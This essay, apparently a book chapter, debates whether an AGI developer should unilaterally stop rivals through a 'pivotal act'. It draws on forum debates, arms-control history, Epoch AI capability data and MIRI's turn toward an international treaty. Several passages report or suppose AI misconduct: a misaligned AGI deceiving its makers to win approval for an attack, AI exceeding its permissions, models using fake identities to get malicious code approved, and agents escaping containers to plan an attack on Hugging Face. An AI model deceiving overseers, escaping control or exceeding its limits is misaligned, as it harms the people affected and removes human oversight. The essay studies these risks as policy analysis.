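The main objection, as a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum put it, is that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." People who talk about pivotal acts are imagining a world like ours, in which they worry about extinction and most organizations don't. Saying that the problem is the United Nations' job doesn't help them unless they have a way to make the United Nations care. Critch had written that there were "many viable options" for regulating AI without leaving everything to one company, and another reader asked for three examples.

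The objection is fair. Neither post has a proposal that a government could adopt. Critch shows that the defenders' conclusion doesn't follow from the danger alone, but people still have to choose between the options that exist.

A commenter whom Critch addressed as John compared AI to gain-of-function research. He said the world had not banned that research, despite having plenty of ideas for regulating it and seeing frightening demonstrations of what it could do. He thought AI would be harder to ban, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function work. Someone replied that governments might respond differently to AI, because a dangerous virus mainly threatens individuals, while an AI that could overthrow a government threatens the people who would decide whether to ban it.

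John also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of acting together. He thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others would react. That means a factor of at least 100, so joint action would have at most a 1% chance of working if acting alone were certain to succeed, and at most 0.3% if acting alone had a 30% chance. The failure to ban one kind of virus research suggests that agreement is hard, but it can't support an estimate that low.

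About a year later, John wrote that he should probably lose some credit for his original comment. There was still no ban on AI research and he did not expect one, but the world had moved "at least marginally closer" to governments stopping it. He was right not to make too much of this, and it doesn't settle whether governments could go further in time.

Another commenter asked what the team would do after melting the GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would start rebuilding their chip factories. The team would need an AI that could defeat all their armies, and would then have to become a government or take one over. The commenter doubted that building an AI to do all this safely would be much easier than solving alignment completely, and so did not think acting alone was obviously easier than convincing governments.

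Bensinger did not object to pivotal processes in principle. He wanted people to search for both acts and processes and choose whichever was most likely to work. But he worried that flaws would go unnoticed in a plan with many layers and participants, and that committees would slow down an otherwise promising project. He liked the idea of slowing the whole field down if the methods were sane and not adversarial. But he thought that slowing a careful developer that was already building and deploying its AGI would be like suicide. He expected someone to destroy the world within a few years of that point, and he expected careful developers to be slower than careless ones anyway.

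He objected more strongly to making the subject taboo. He argued that someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should still want people to be ready, and that they won't be if they are afraid to discuss it. He gave pivotal processes a 2–5% chance of being how humanity is saved, if it is saved, and the person he was debating gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance. Neither showed how he had arrived at his figure, so the similarity mostly reflects how little evidence they had.

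Bensinger is right that people should be able to analyze pivotal acts openly. This is compatible with most of what Critch says, because an essay about what a developer might someday need to do creates much less fear than a developer hiring people to do it.

Two comments suggested ways to narrow the gap. One treated technical and political ability as substitutes, so that having less of one means needing more of the other. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and someone who could persuade the whole world would need no superintelligence. Neither is realistic, so any workable plan will need some of both. Critch liked this idea and said he had considered writing about the tradeoff between doing the most good alone and preserving norms of consent.

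The other proposed a contract in which AGI developers would agree in advance that when one of them built the first AI, the rest would stop at its request, and its creator would treat them well in return. Force would then be necessary only against those who refused to cooperate. This is the most concrete proposal in either discussion, and under it many of the targets of a pivotal act would already have agreed to stop. But it leaves out everybody who doesn't build AI, and the signatories would need a way to check that the first AI was safe before they switched off their own.

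### What DeepMind's alignment researchers thought

In August 2022, DeepMind research scientist Victoria Krakovna published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, which gives eight team members' reactions to Yudkowsky's list. They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind. The claim that a pivotal act is necessary was among the four arguments they disagreed with most.

They thought somebody had to end the period of acute risk, but they rejected the assumption that a few people, acting alone, would end it through one sudden action. When a reader asked whether their doubts were about facts or values, a team member replied that they were mainly about facts, because most of the team thought such an action was unlikely to be necessary. They also had objections of principle, including Critch's.

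In their individual comments, one mostly agreed that a pivotal act was necessary but thought that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another strongly disagreed and listed better uses for an AGI, such as explaining the risks of misalignment, devising better regulation and persuading people to adopt stronger restrictions. This person also pictured a tiny group wanting to build a dangerously ambitious AGI while the vast majority of people preferred more limited systems, the reverse of the usual picture in which a tiny group saves the world.

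That last comment is striking coming from an employee of a company that was trying to build AGI. If most people would oppose building the dangerous system once they understood it, a developer who wants to stop it has plenty of potential allies, a point the defenders' argument tends to skip.

The team was less united about whether cooperation could work. Of the four who commented on Yudkowsky's claim that the world can't simply decide not to build AGI, three called it unclear and one mostly disagreed. One thought cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the danger or buy time. Two people rejected the claim that weaker, narrower AI would be insufficient, but "more on principle", and said researchers still had to work out how to use such systems to reduce the risk. Several agreed, with qualifications, that no weak action could prevent every other AGI.

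Eight people at one company are a small sample, and employees of an AGI developer have a reason to dislike a theory in which AGI developers attack each other. Their opinions still matter because a pivotal act would need the cooperation of people in jobs like theirs. Krakovna later wrote that she had not repeated the survey but expected the overall pattern to hold, possibly with somewhat more disagreement with Yudkowsky.

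Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has since questioned an earlier step in the defenders' argument. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. He considers that outcome plausible enough to justify significant effort to prevent it. Someone with that view has reason to work on alignment and regulation, but much less reason to risk a pivotal act.

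### A team that finds itself able to act

Scott Alexander agreed with Critch that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act. But he defended a norm for the much rarer situation in which a good person who cares about the world happens to end up with an AI that could carry one out. He thought that person should take the opportunity.

He reasoned that by reaching AGI, the team would have learned that AGI had arrived, that other developers were probably close behind, and that existing regulation was inadequate, since it had not stopped the team. He didn't expect the norm to speed up the race, because bad people can seize power whatever the norms are, and good people should be equally happy for any other good team to get there first.

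The inference about regulation is weaker than it looks, because rules that let a careful team proceed might still stop a careless one, and might have let the careful team proceed because it was careful. Alexander's argument about racing also assumes that the good teams recognize each other. Developers who disagree about alignment, or who live in rival countries, may each see the other as the danger. A norm also affects behavior only if people know about it in advance, and if every developer knows that its competitors would feel obliged to shut it down, the norm creates much of the fear that Critch was worried about.

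Alexander was more concerned that a team might act without being sure its own AI was aligned. He thought the team should weigh the risk of acting now against the risk of waiting, as in any ordinary decision, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased in doing so. Critch's prediction about rash use suggests one. People who have spent years preparing for a moment will be inclined to believe it has come, especially if waiting could let a competitor overtake them.

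A further comment describes the sort of case in which acting seems most justified. A team's AGI has just become enormously powerful and is waiting for instructions. It reports that a second project is one day behind and has failed at alignment. The commenter favored either a cyberattack that only disabled the other AI or having the AGI take over and build a utopia at once. The cyberattack seems hard to condemn if the report is true, but the team learns of the emergency from the AGI itself. A misaligned AGI that wanted permission to attack a competitor would give the same report, and the team would have a day to work out whether its own AGI was aligned.

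Critch similarly warned that an AGI carrying out such a large intervention might be deceptive, or misaligned in ways its makers did not understand. An AGI could also do great harm just by exceeding its permissions, because to destroy the targeted computers it would need access to many others that it must leave alone.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its AI does not reliably stay within its limits. Ordinarily, the developer could postpone the release and keep working on the problem. But if it believed a rival was a day away from killing everyone, it would find it much harder to leave its own AI switched off.

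## Would someone else build it?

A developer who believes that a rival is about to build an unaligned AGI is forecasting other people's plans. Scientists and governments have acted on similar forecasts about weapons, and some of those forecasts were badly wrong. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) describes two of the best-known American mistakes, drawing mainly on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and *The Doomsday Machine* by Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy.

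### The German bomb and the missile gap

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. He then helped start the program that built the bomb, because he believed Hitler would otherwise get one first. The fear was sensible, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy element and nobody saw why Germany should fall behind. In August 1939, a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to set up an American program. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year.

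By June 1942 Germany had decided against a full atomic bomb program. Its experts expected one to take three or four years to build, too late to affect the war, and arms factories needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the program's principal scientist, also couldn't guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, resigned after learning in late 1944 that there was no German program to deter. He had already reasoned that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first if the Americans were taking so long, and his colleagues could have worked this out too. He was the only scientist to leave for this reason, and he kept the reason to himself under threat of deportation. The others finished the bomb after Germany had surrendered, and the United States dropped it on Japan.

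The second mistake began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. An official American study, the Gaither Report, warned of a "missile gap". In 1958 Ellsberg joined RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. There he read secret estimates that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. With that many, they could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

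In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages".

The low number also undermined Ellsberg's beliefs about Soviet aims. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in those years, when a surprise attack might have worked, and had chosen not to. The experts had misjudged both Soviet capabilities and intentions.

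In both cases, the truth came out after two to four years but didn't stop the program. Secrecy is part of the explanation. The government classified the 1961 estimate above "Top Secret", so few of the people who believed in the gap could learn that it had never existed. A developer planning a pivotal act would probably also depend on secret information about its rivals, and few outsiders could correct errors in it.

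The people who made these mistakes were sincere and very capable. Ellsberg and a colleague, both in their late twenties, didn't join RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Belfield has heard people who work on AI risk say the same.

### The Soviet bomb

Anyone who said in 1945 that someone else would build the bomb was right. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years later, on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had expected it to take a decade.

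But Belfield attributes the Soviets' speed to large-scale espionage against the Manhattan Project, and speculates that without the American sprint, nuclear weapons might have arrived a decade later. Even if that guess is wrong, the espionage is a problem for anyone who builds a dangerous technology because others will, since the leader's work can be what lets the others build it.

Readers of the essay raised a good objection, that it picked two cases in which people overestimated a rival and mentioned the opposite error only in passing. The author accepted this and said he meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not a count of which error is more common. He also describes a "bomber gap" in the 1950s, when American estimates put Soviet long-range bombers in the hundreds while the Soviets had about 30 of the main type, and suggests the British-German battleship race of the early 1900s as a possible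 case of judging a rival correctly. A handful of cases like these can't show how often people overestimate their rivals.

The other objection was that this criticism relied on hindsight. Because the possible winner was Hitler, starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable even if the chance of a German bomb was small. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right at the time.

This defense covers a pivotal act less well. In 1941 the Americans could start a bomb program as insurance and decide later whether to use the bomb, or stop if they turned out to be wrong about Germany. A developer who destroys the world's GPUs has already done the harm and run whatever risk there was that its own AGI was unaligned. A 20% chance that the rival is real might justify preparing, but it is a poor reason to carry out an irreversible act.

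The AI prediction also differs from the two mistakes in a way that favors the defenders. Each mistake concerned one named rival at a particular time, whereas Yudkowsky predicts that somebody will eventually build an unaligned AGI, which could come true in far more ways. The equivalent prediction about nuclear weapons did come true, since the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs within twenty years of Hiroshima. But deciding to carry out a pivotal act now, when waiting might allow an agreement or a safer AGI, requires a narrower forecast of who is close and how close they are. American experts overestimated Germany's progress toward a bomb and the Soviet missile force, and underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb.

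### How the prediction can make itself true

Suppose two developers must each choose whether to build an AGI now or wait until somebody has solved alignment. If both wait, both do very well. If one builds while the other waits, the one who waits loses everything, and the builder gets a hurried and rather unsafe AGI. If both build, both are in a dangerous race. With invented numbers, one developer's results are:

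| | The other waits | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It waits** | 100 | 0 |
| **It builds** | 40 | 20 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other builds. Waiting is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, and building is worth 40 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p*, which simplifies to 40 − 20*p*. Waiting is better when *p* is below 75%.

A developer that sees a 60% chance of its rival building still waits, because waiting is worth 40 and building 28. If a rumor raises that estimate to 80%, waiting is worth 20 and building 24, so the developer builds. If both developers hear such rumors about each other, both build and end up with 20 instead of 100. Each can then cite the other's project as proof that it was right to worry, even though the other would have waited if it had felt safer. Critch's prediction about racing would work the same way, because a known plan to attack rivals would raise everyone's *p*.

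Something like this may have happened with biological weapons. The United States gave up its program in 1969, but Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Other factors contributed too, including the influence of the officials and scientists who ran the program.

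More rivals make waiting harder. If four rivals each have an independent 30% chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is 76%. That is just over the limit, even though each rival will probably wait.

A defender could object that 100 is too high a value for waiting together, since Yudkowsky thinks that shared restraint usually only postpones the danger. If it is worth 50 instead, waiting is better only while *p* is below about 33%. Shared restraint would then break down much more easily, so a lot depends on whether people would use the extra time well.

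The value of 40 for building alone matters even more, because it depends on the builder's own AGI having a fair chance of turning out safe. Yudkowsky thinks that almost any AGI built with present methods would kill its makers and everyone else. If building is therefore worth only 5 whatever the other does, waiting is better until *p* reaches 95%, or 90% if shared restraint is worth only 50. Someone who thinks AGI is this deadly has very little reason to race. People who trust their own AGI but not their rival's have the most reason, and two rivals can easily think this way about each other.

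### How crowded the field is

Competing developers are building AI models today. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into one index of model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 through June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

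A company sometimes leads for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini and then its o1 held first place for a combined 194 days. Some changes in first place involved score differences too small for the index to measure reliably. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, each with a margin of error of several points, so the index could not show which company was ahead.

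Other developers are not far behind the leaders. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or six under a stricter definition of catching up. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

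These figures probably understate how far behind the followers are. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, and leading companies sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares results on public and private tests, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's figure, the real gap is closer to eight months than four.

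Reaching a given level of capability also takes less computation over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and less than six months later Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored within two points of it. Epoch's data include a rough estimate that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5.

This evidence supports the defenders' prediction. Several companies are at or near the frontier, others follow within months, and anyone can keep a copy of an open model forever. If the trend continues until AGI, a second AGI would follow the first very soon, and persuading one company to stop would make little difference.

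A short lead would also make a pivotal act harder to carry out. In Yudkowsky's best case, the first few developers would have between three months and two years before AGI spread. Of the models that have led since GPT-4, only two kept the lead for three months, and neither kept it for 100 days. During its lead, a developer would have to recognize that it had an AGI, establish that it was aligned, choose an act and carry it out. If this took six months and the lead lasted seven weeks, rivals would have a comparable system for more than four months before the developer finished. They might defend themselves or attempt a pivotal act of their own.

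When many developers are close to building AGI, it is more likely that one of them will cause a disaster if nobody intervenes, but less likely that any single developer could prevent it. Competition also pressures that developer to skip the slowest step, which is probably checking its own AGI. The defenders' argument is strongest when many rivals are coming but the leader still has plenty of time, and those conditions are hard to meet together.

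One reply is that a company may have a model for months before releasing it, so its private lead could be longer than its public one. Another is that the first AGI might speed up its maker's research so much that rivals could not close even a seven-week lead. Past test scores don't rule out such a speedup, but a developer who relies on it is assuming that rivals will suddenly stop catching up just when it matters most.

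The data also don't show what would happen if the leaders stopped. Epoch measured how quickly followers reach a point that somebody else has already passed. Some followers train on the output of leading models, hire people who worked on them, or learn from the leader which methods are worth funding. Without a leader, they would have to work out the methods themselves, which could take much longer than four months. Nobody has observed this case, so the strongest version of the prediction, that others would build AGI anyway if the leaders held back, is still a guess, though quite a plausible one given how many well-funded companies are trying.

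### The same argument inside the companies

The argument "If we don't, somebody else will" can also be used to justify continuing to build AGI. A reader of Belfield's essay concluded that people should avoid planning around pivotal acts, and that AGI companies should stop excusing their own research by assuming that others are probably closer to AGI. Belfield agreed with both conclusions.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is an unusually clear case because it had promised to stop. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's earlier policy on catastrophic risks, which required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise. An executive explained that it made no sense to "make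 unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

The company argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (announcement quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). This is reasonable as a claim about a single pause. If one of two companies tied on Epoch's index stopped, the world would reach the next level of capability at nearly the same date, and the company that stopped would have less influence over how it went.

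Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*, the company would still consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there were strong evidence that every company developing highly capable models was using robust safety measures.

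Epoch describes a field in which hardly any company keeps a significant lead for long. If every company adopted Anthropic's policy, none would be far enough ahead to slow down alone, and each would be waiting for evidence about the others. Nobody would pause, and each company would be right that its rivals weren't going to. By announcing the policy, Anthropic also told competitors that it was less likely to stop, which gave them slightly more reason to keep going.

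Still, a promise to slow down if others do is better than none. In the example of the two developers, it gets both of them to the 100 if each can see what the other is doing. It may also be more honest than a promise to pause alone that the company would have broken under pressure. Positions have kept changing since then. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and other AI leaders say they support pacing the advance of AI.

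Anthropic and the defenders of pivotal acts draw different conclusions from the same prediction. Anthropic concludes that it should keep building, while the defenders conclude that whoever builds AGI first must stop others from building it. But a pivotal act of the kind Yudkowsky described requires an AGI, so anyone who plans one must also build an AGI, which gives everyone else another rival to fear.

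### Whether what they build would be lethal

"Someone else will build AGI" is only part of the prediction. The rest is that this AGI would be unaligned and that it would kill everyone. People often run these together as "if we stop, someone else will destroy the world", but different evidence bears on each part:

- **Somebody builds an AGI.** The number of competitors, the falling cost of training and the companies' stated plans all make this likelier. The main doubt is whether progress on tests will lead to a system that can do nearly all intellectual work.
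- **It is unaligned.** Researchers can test present systems for this, though a system may behave differently once it is far more capable.
- **It kills everyone.** No direct evidence is possible beforehand. People have to reason from what a system could do if it tried, and from how well others could resist it.

Each step lowers the overall probability. If there is a 90% chance that somebody builds AGI, a 50% chance that at least one AGI is unaligned, and a 50% chance that an unaligned AGI kills everyone, the chance that everyone is killed is about 23%. To reach 95%, the three chances would have to average more than 98%. Yudkowsky thinks all three are close to certain, but Epoch's figures can support only the first.

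There is some evidence for the second. CBS News reports that AI models have been taking unauthorized actions. In the most recent case, models created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. This is worrying because an unaligned AGI would be expected to deceive people to get around restrictions. It shows that some developers can't yet reliably keep their systems within limits, but not that later systems will have goals that lead to human extinction, which is the step Rohin Shah questioned.

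The number of builders affects this step too, but how much depends on why an AGI fails. The risk climbs steeply with each added builder only if their failures are independent, but companies use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and read each other's papers. If alignment with those methods either works for everyone or fails for everyone, a 10% risk stays at 10% however many companies build an AGI. Failures are presumably only partly shared, since some developers are more careful than others. To the extent that they are shared, the main danger is the first AGI, even if it was built to carry out the pivotal act.

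The Soviet bomb shows why the separation matters. Szilard and about 70 other scientists warned in July 1945 that if rival powers had nuclear weapons without any control, cities would be in constant danger of "sudden annihilation". Rivals did get them, and President Kennedy later put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. But there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet test. An American who wanted to use the four-year US monopoly to stop the Soviets by force could have been right that they would build the bomb and still wrong that everyone's survival depended on preventing it.

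A defender would answer that a bomb does nothing until somebody decides to use it, and people who could be killed in retaliation have strong reasons not to. An unaligned AGI might make that decision itself, with no fear of retaliation. This is a good answer, but it depends entirely on the system's goals and capabilities, which we can't infer from the fact that several other companies are seven weeks behind.

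## Could governments agree in time?

A developer doesn't need to attack its rivals if governments stop all of them first. In October 2022 comments on Soares's essay, Haydn Belfield and Rob Bensinger argued about whether governments could do that. They disagreed mostly about how much time governments would have and how much they would need.

### One year, five years or fifty

Bensinger expected AI to overtake scientists about as quickly as it had overtaken Go players. In less than a year, Go programs went from being unable to beat any professional in a standard game to beating everyone. He thought people might have only one year, or perhaps five, between the first AI that matched top scientists and AIs that far surpassed them. He thought most plans for governing AI seemed to need more like fifty years, during which governments could watch human-level AGIs cause smaller disasters, react, and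 correct their mistakes. He thought humanity could survive with so little time, but not by slowly building a consensus and new international institutions.

Belfield replied that fifty years was too pessimistic, and pointed to arms control. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968, and countries signed one in 1972. New START, a 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, took about two years. He concluded that two countries can agree on a treaty with monitoring in less than five years. He also expected major states to be able to build dangerous AI long before individuals could. They could therefore make an agreement first, then stop the technology from spreading, and then regulate companies and individuals.

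Bensinger's estimate of fifty years includes the time needed to learn how to govern a technology by trial and error, while Belfield's estimate of five covers only negotiations between governments that already want a deal. Bensinger's one to five years also begin when AI matches the best scientists, and governments can start negotiating before then. MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, and their median answer was that AGI was nine years away (Bourgon 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). Adding Bensinger's one to five years would give governments ten to fourteen years from the date of the poll.

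Belfield's broader comparison is less encouraging than his treaty dates. He likened 2022 to early 1962, when some politicians already worried about a nuclear arms race but the Cuban Missile Crisis had not yet frightened them. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, so at the same pace, an AI treaty would come in about 2032.

### How long arms control took

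Belfield's dates are right, but they leave out some of the work:

| Agreement | Start | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 (British proposal) | April 1972 | March 1975 |
| SALT I, the first US–Soviet limits on long-range nuclear weapons | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 |
| START I, the first large cuts in those weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 |
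| New START | Spring 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 |

The United States and the Soviet Union had planned to announce the SALT talks on 21 August 1968 and begin them several weeks later. The Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia on 20 August, which delayed the talks by more than a year. Belfield, who wrote that the talks were due to start on 21 August, suggested that SALT I might have come sooner without the invasion. The delay shows how easily an unrelated crisis can use up the time governments have to reach an agreement.

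New START was quick partly because its negotiators could adapt the inspections in START I, which had taken nine years to negotiate. An AI treaty would have no such predecessor. Belfield also chose treaties that succeeded. The nuclear powers began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958, countries signed one in 1996, and it has never come into force.

The political mood also affects whether governments agree. Heather Williams, in CSIS's *Should the United States Extend New START Limits?*, calls arms control "a product of its time" and recalls that senior statesmen openly called for a world without nuclear weapons in the years before New START. That mood didn't last. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to CISAC's *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, and President Trump said he wanted to negotiate a better one.

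The Biological Weapons Convention is the most worrying precedent. It did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous weapons program. Western governments learned how large the program was only about two decades later, after scientists defected. If a single secret AGI project could kill everyone, a treaty that failed this way would be almost worthless.

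An AGI project should be harder to hide, though. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, while a biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. The motive to cheat might also be weaker. Soviet leaders thought secret biological weapons would protect them, but a government that expected any superintelligence to kill its own makers would have no reason to build one in secret. That depends on governments believing in the danger, and so far few seem to.

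### An agreement before anyone deploys AGI

Belfield's own proposal deals with a country that learns a rival will probably be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The country could accept this, threaten the rival with sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, or negotiate. He thought an agreement before deployment might be the least bad choice, although he admitted it seemed unlikely.

The agreement's two main clauses would bar anyone from deploying the AI until its makers had proved it was aligned, and require the countries to settle beforehand what they could use it for. Belfield expected medical research and clean energy to cause little trouble. He expected more controversy over using AI to prevent global catastrophes, which is the purpose of a pivotal act, because it could involve surveillance of other countries and affect their defenses.

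He called the negotiation a "short reflection", by analogy with the long reflection that Soares wants to leave until after the emergency. Some of the bargaining would happen while each side could still refuse. To check compliance, inspectors might visit data centers and interview researchers, and the hardware might need permission from both countries before starting a large job. Belfield wasn't sure that such checks could ever reassure rivals enough, and he wanted more research on them.

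### The defenders turn to a treaty

MIRI has since moved much closer to Belfield's view. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote in early 2024 that in 2023 MIRI had begun putting more effort into persuading major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI by international agreement. He said such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of.

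*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) said the halt would have to last "a very long time", until the world found a realistic way forward. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the aim of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By mid-June, Bensinger had proposed a US-led international alliance to halt progress toward superintelligence, according to *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024).

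In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Soares said in an interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), that the world needs a global ban on superintelligence research and development.

Four members of MIRI's technical governance team then drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these main rules:

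- **Training.** Nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would be free of both.
- **Chips.** Governments would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
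- **Research.** Countries would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to disrupt a project directly.

The training limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow. But people could still use existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialized uses such as self-driving cars.

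A halt by only one or two countries would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next competitor to catch up in perhaps two years. But they think the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else by offering access to AI infrastructure and imposing sanctions where necessary.

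Soares thinks this would be easier than stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he told a Harvard audience that advanced chips depend on extremely fragile supply chains. He is probably right that this makes chips easier to control than ideas or software. But countries have accepted limits on nuclear weapons partly because they had seen what the weapons do, and there has been no such demonstration of superintelligence.

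### Why they changed their minds

One explanation for MIRI's change is that its leaders always preferred consent and turned to governments once an agreement looked possible. Soares's remark in 2022 that a worldwide collaboration would be ideal fits this explanation, as does the timing. In early 2023, Yudkowsky explained the danger on a popular podcast and in *TIME* magazine, and the response was more reasonable than MIRI had expected. Later that year, the majority leader of the US Senate opened a forum on AI by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Bourgon, who was there, wrote that MIRI would not have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

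This doesn't explain why they learned it so late. Bourgon says MIRI had mostly done alignment research and tried to reach people who might do technical work. When Yudkowsky said in 2021 that no government would knowingly go along with a pivotal act, he and his colleagues had apparently made little effort to convince any government of the danger.

The less flattering explanation is that the pessimists of 2022 overstated the claim that nothing but a pivotal act would work. That would explain their surprise, because they had assumed how officials would react without doing much to find out. But it doesn't explain why they still expect to fail. No government had agreed to a halt by December 2026, and if none ever does, they will have been right. They had also left room for error, since Yudkowsky said only that he could see no alternative, and Bensinger gave pivotal processes a small chance of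 success.

Both explanations leave out the first reason Bourgon gives, which is that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. Suppose someone thought a pivotal act had a 5% chance of saving humanity and a treaty a 2% chance. If they later lowered their estimate for the pivotal act to 1%, they would switch to the treaty even if they had learned nothing new about governments and didn't care about consent.

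I think a mild version of the second explanation is the best supported. The earlier claim about governments was more confident than the search behind it justified, though it may still be true. MIRI's leaders deserve credit for testing it and saying publicly that they had changed their minds. People who wanted an excuse to seize power would have had little reason to do either.

### What governments and companies did in 2026

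In 2022 Belfield said that AI had not yet had its Cuban Missile Crisis. The closest event so far came in 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their software containers and planned an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a *Foreign Affairs* article in Greek translation, says the agents acted without human prompting. The incident was far less frightening than the missile crisis, but it gave governments a real case to discuss.

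In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and other companies' leaders also made commitments. Experts assessed these in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). That month, American lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), and world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' call but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

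Before Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that month, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also warned against ruling out a slowdown. Axios reported afterwards that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. In Belfield's comparison, the channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in 1963. It is a real step, but SALT I, which limited the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons, came nine years after the hotline.

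The American government has refused to go much further. Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a form of self-policing. In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement, and it would not slow AI development. Trump said on the same trip that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

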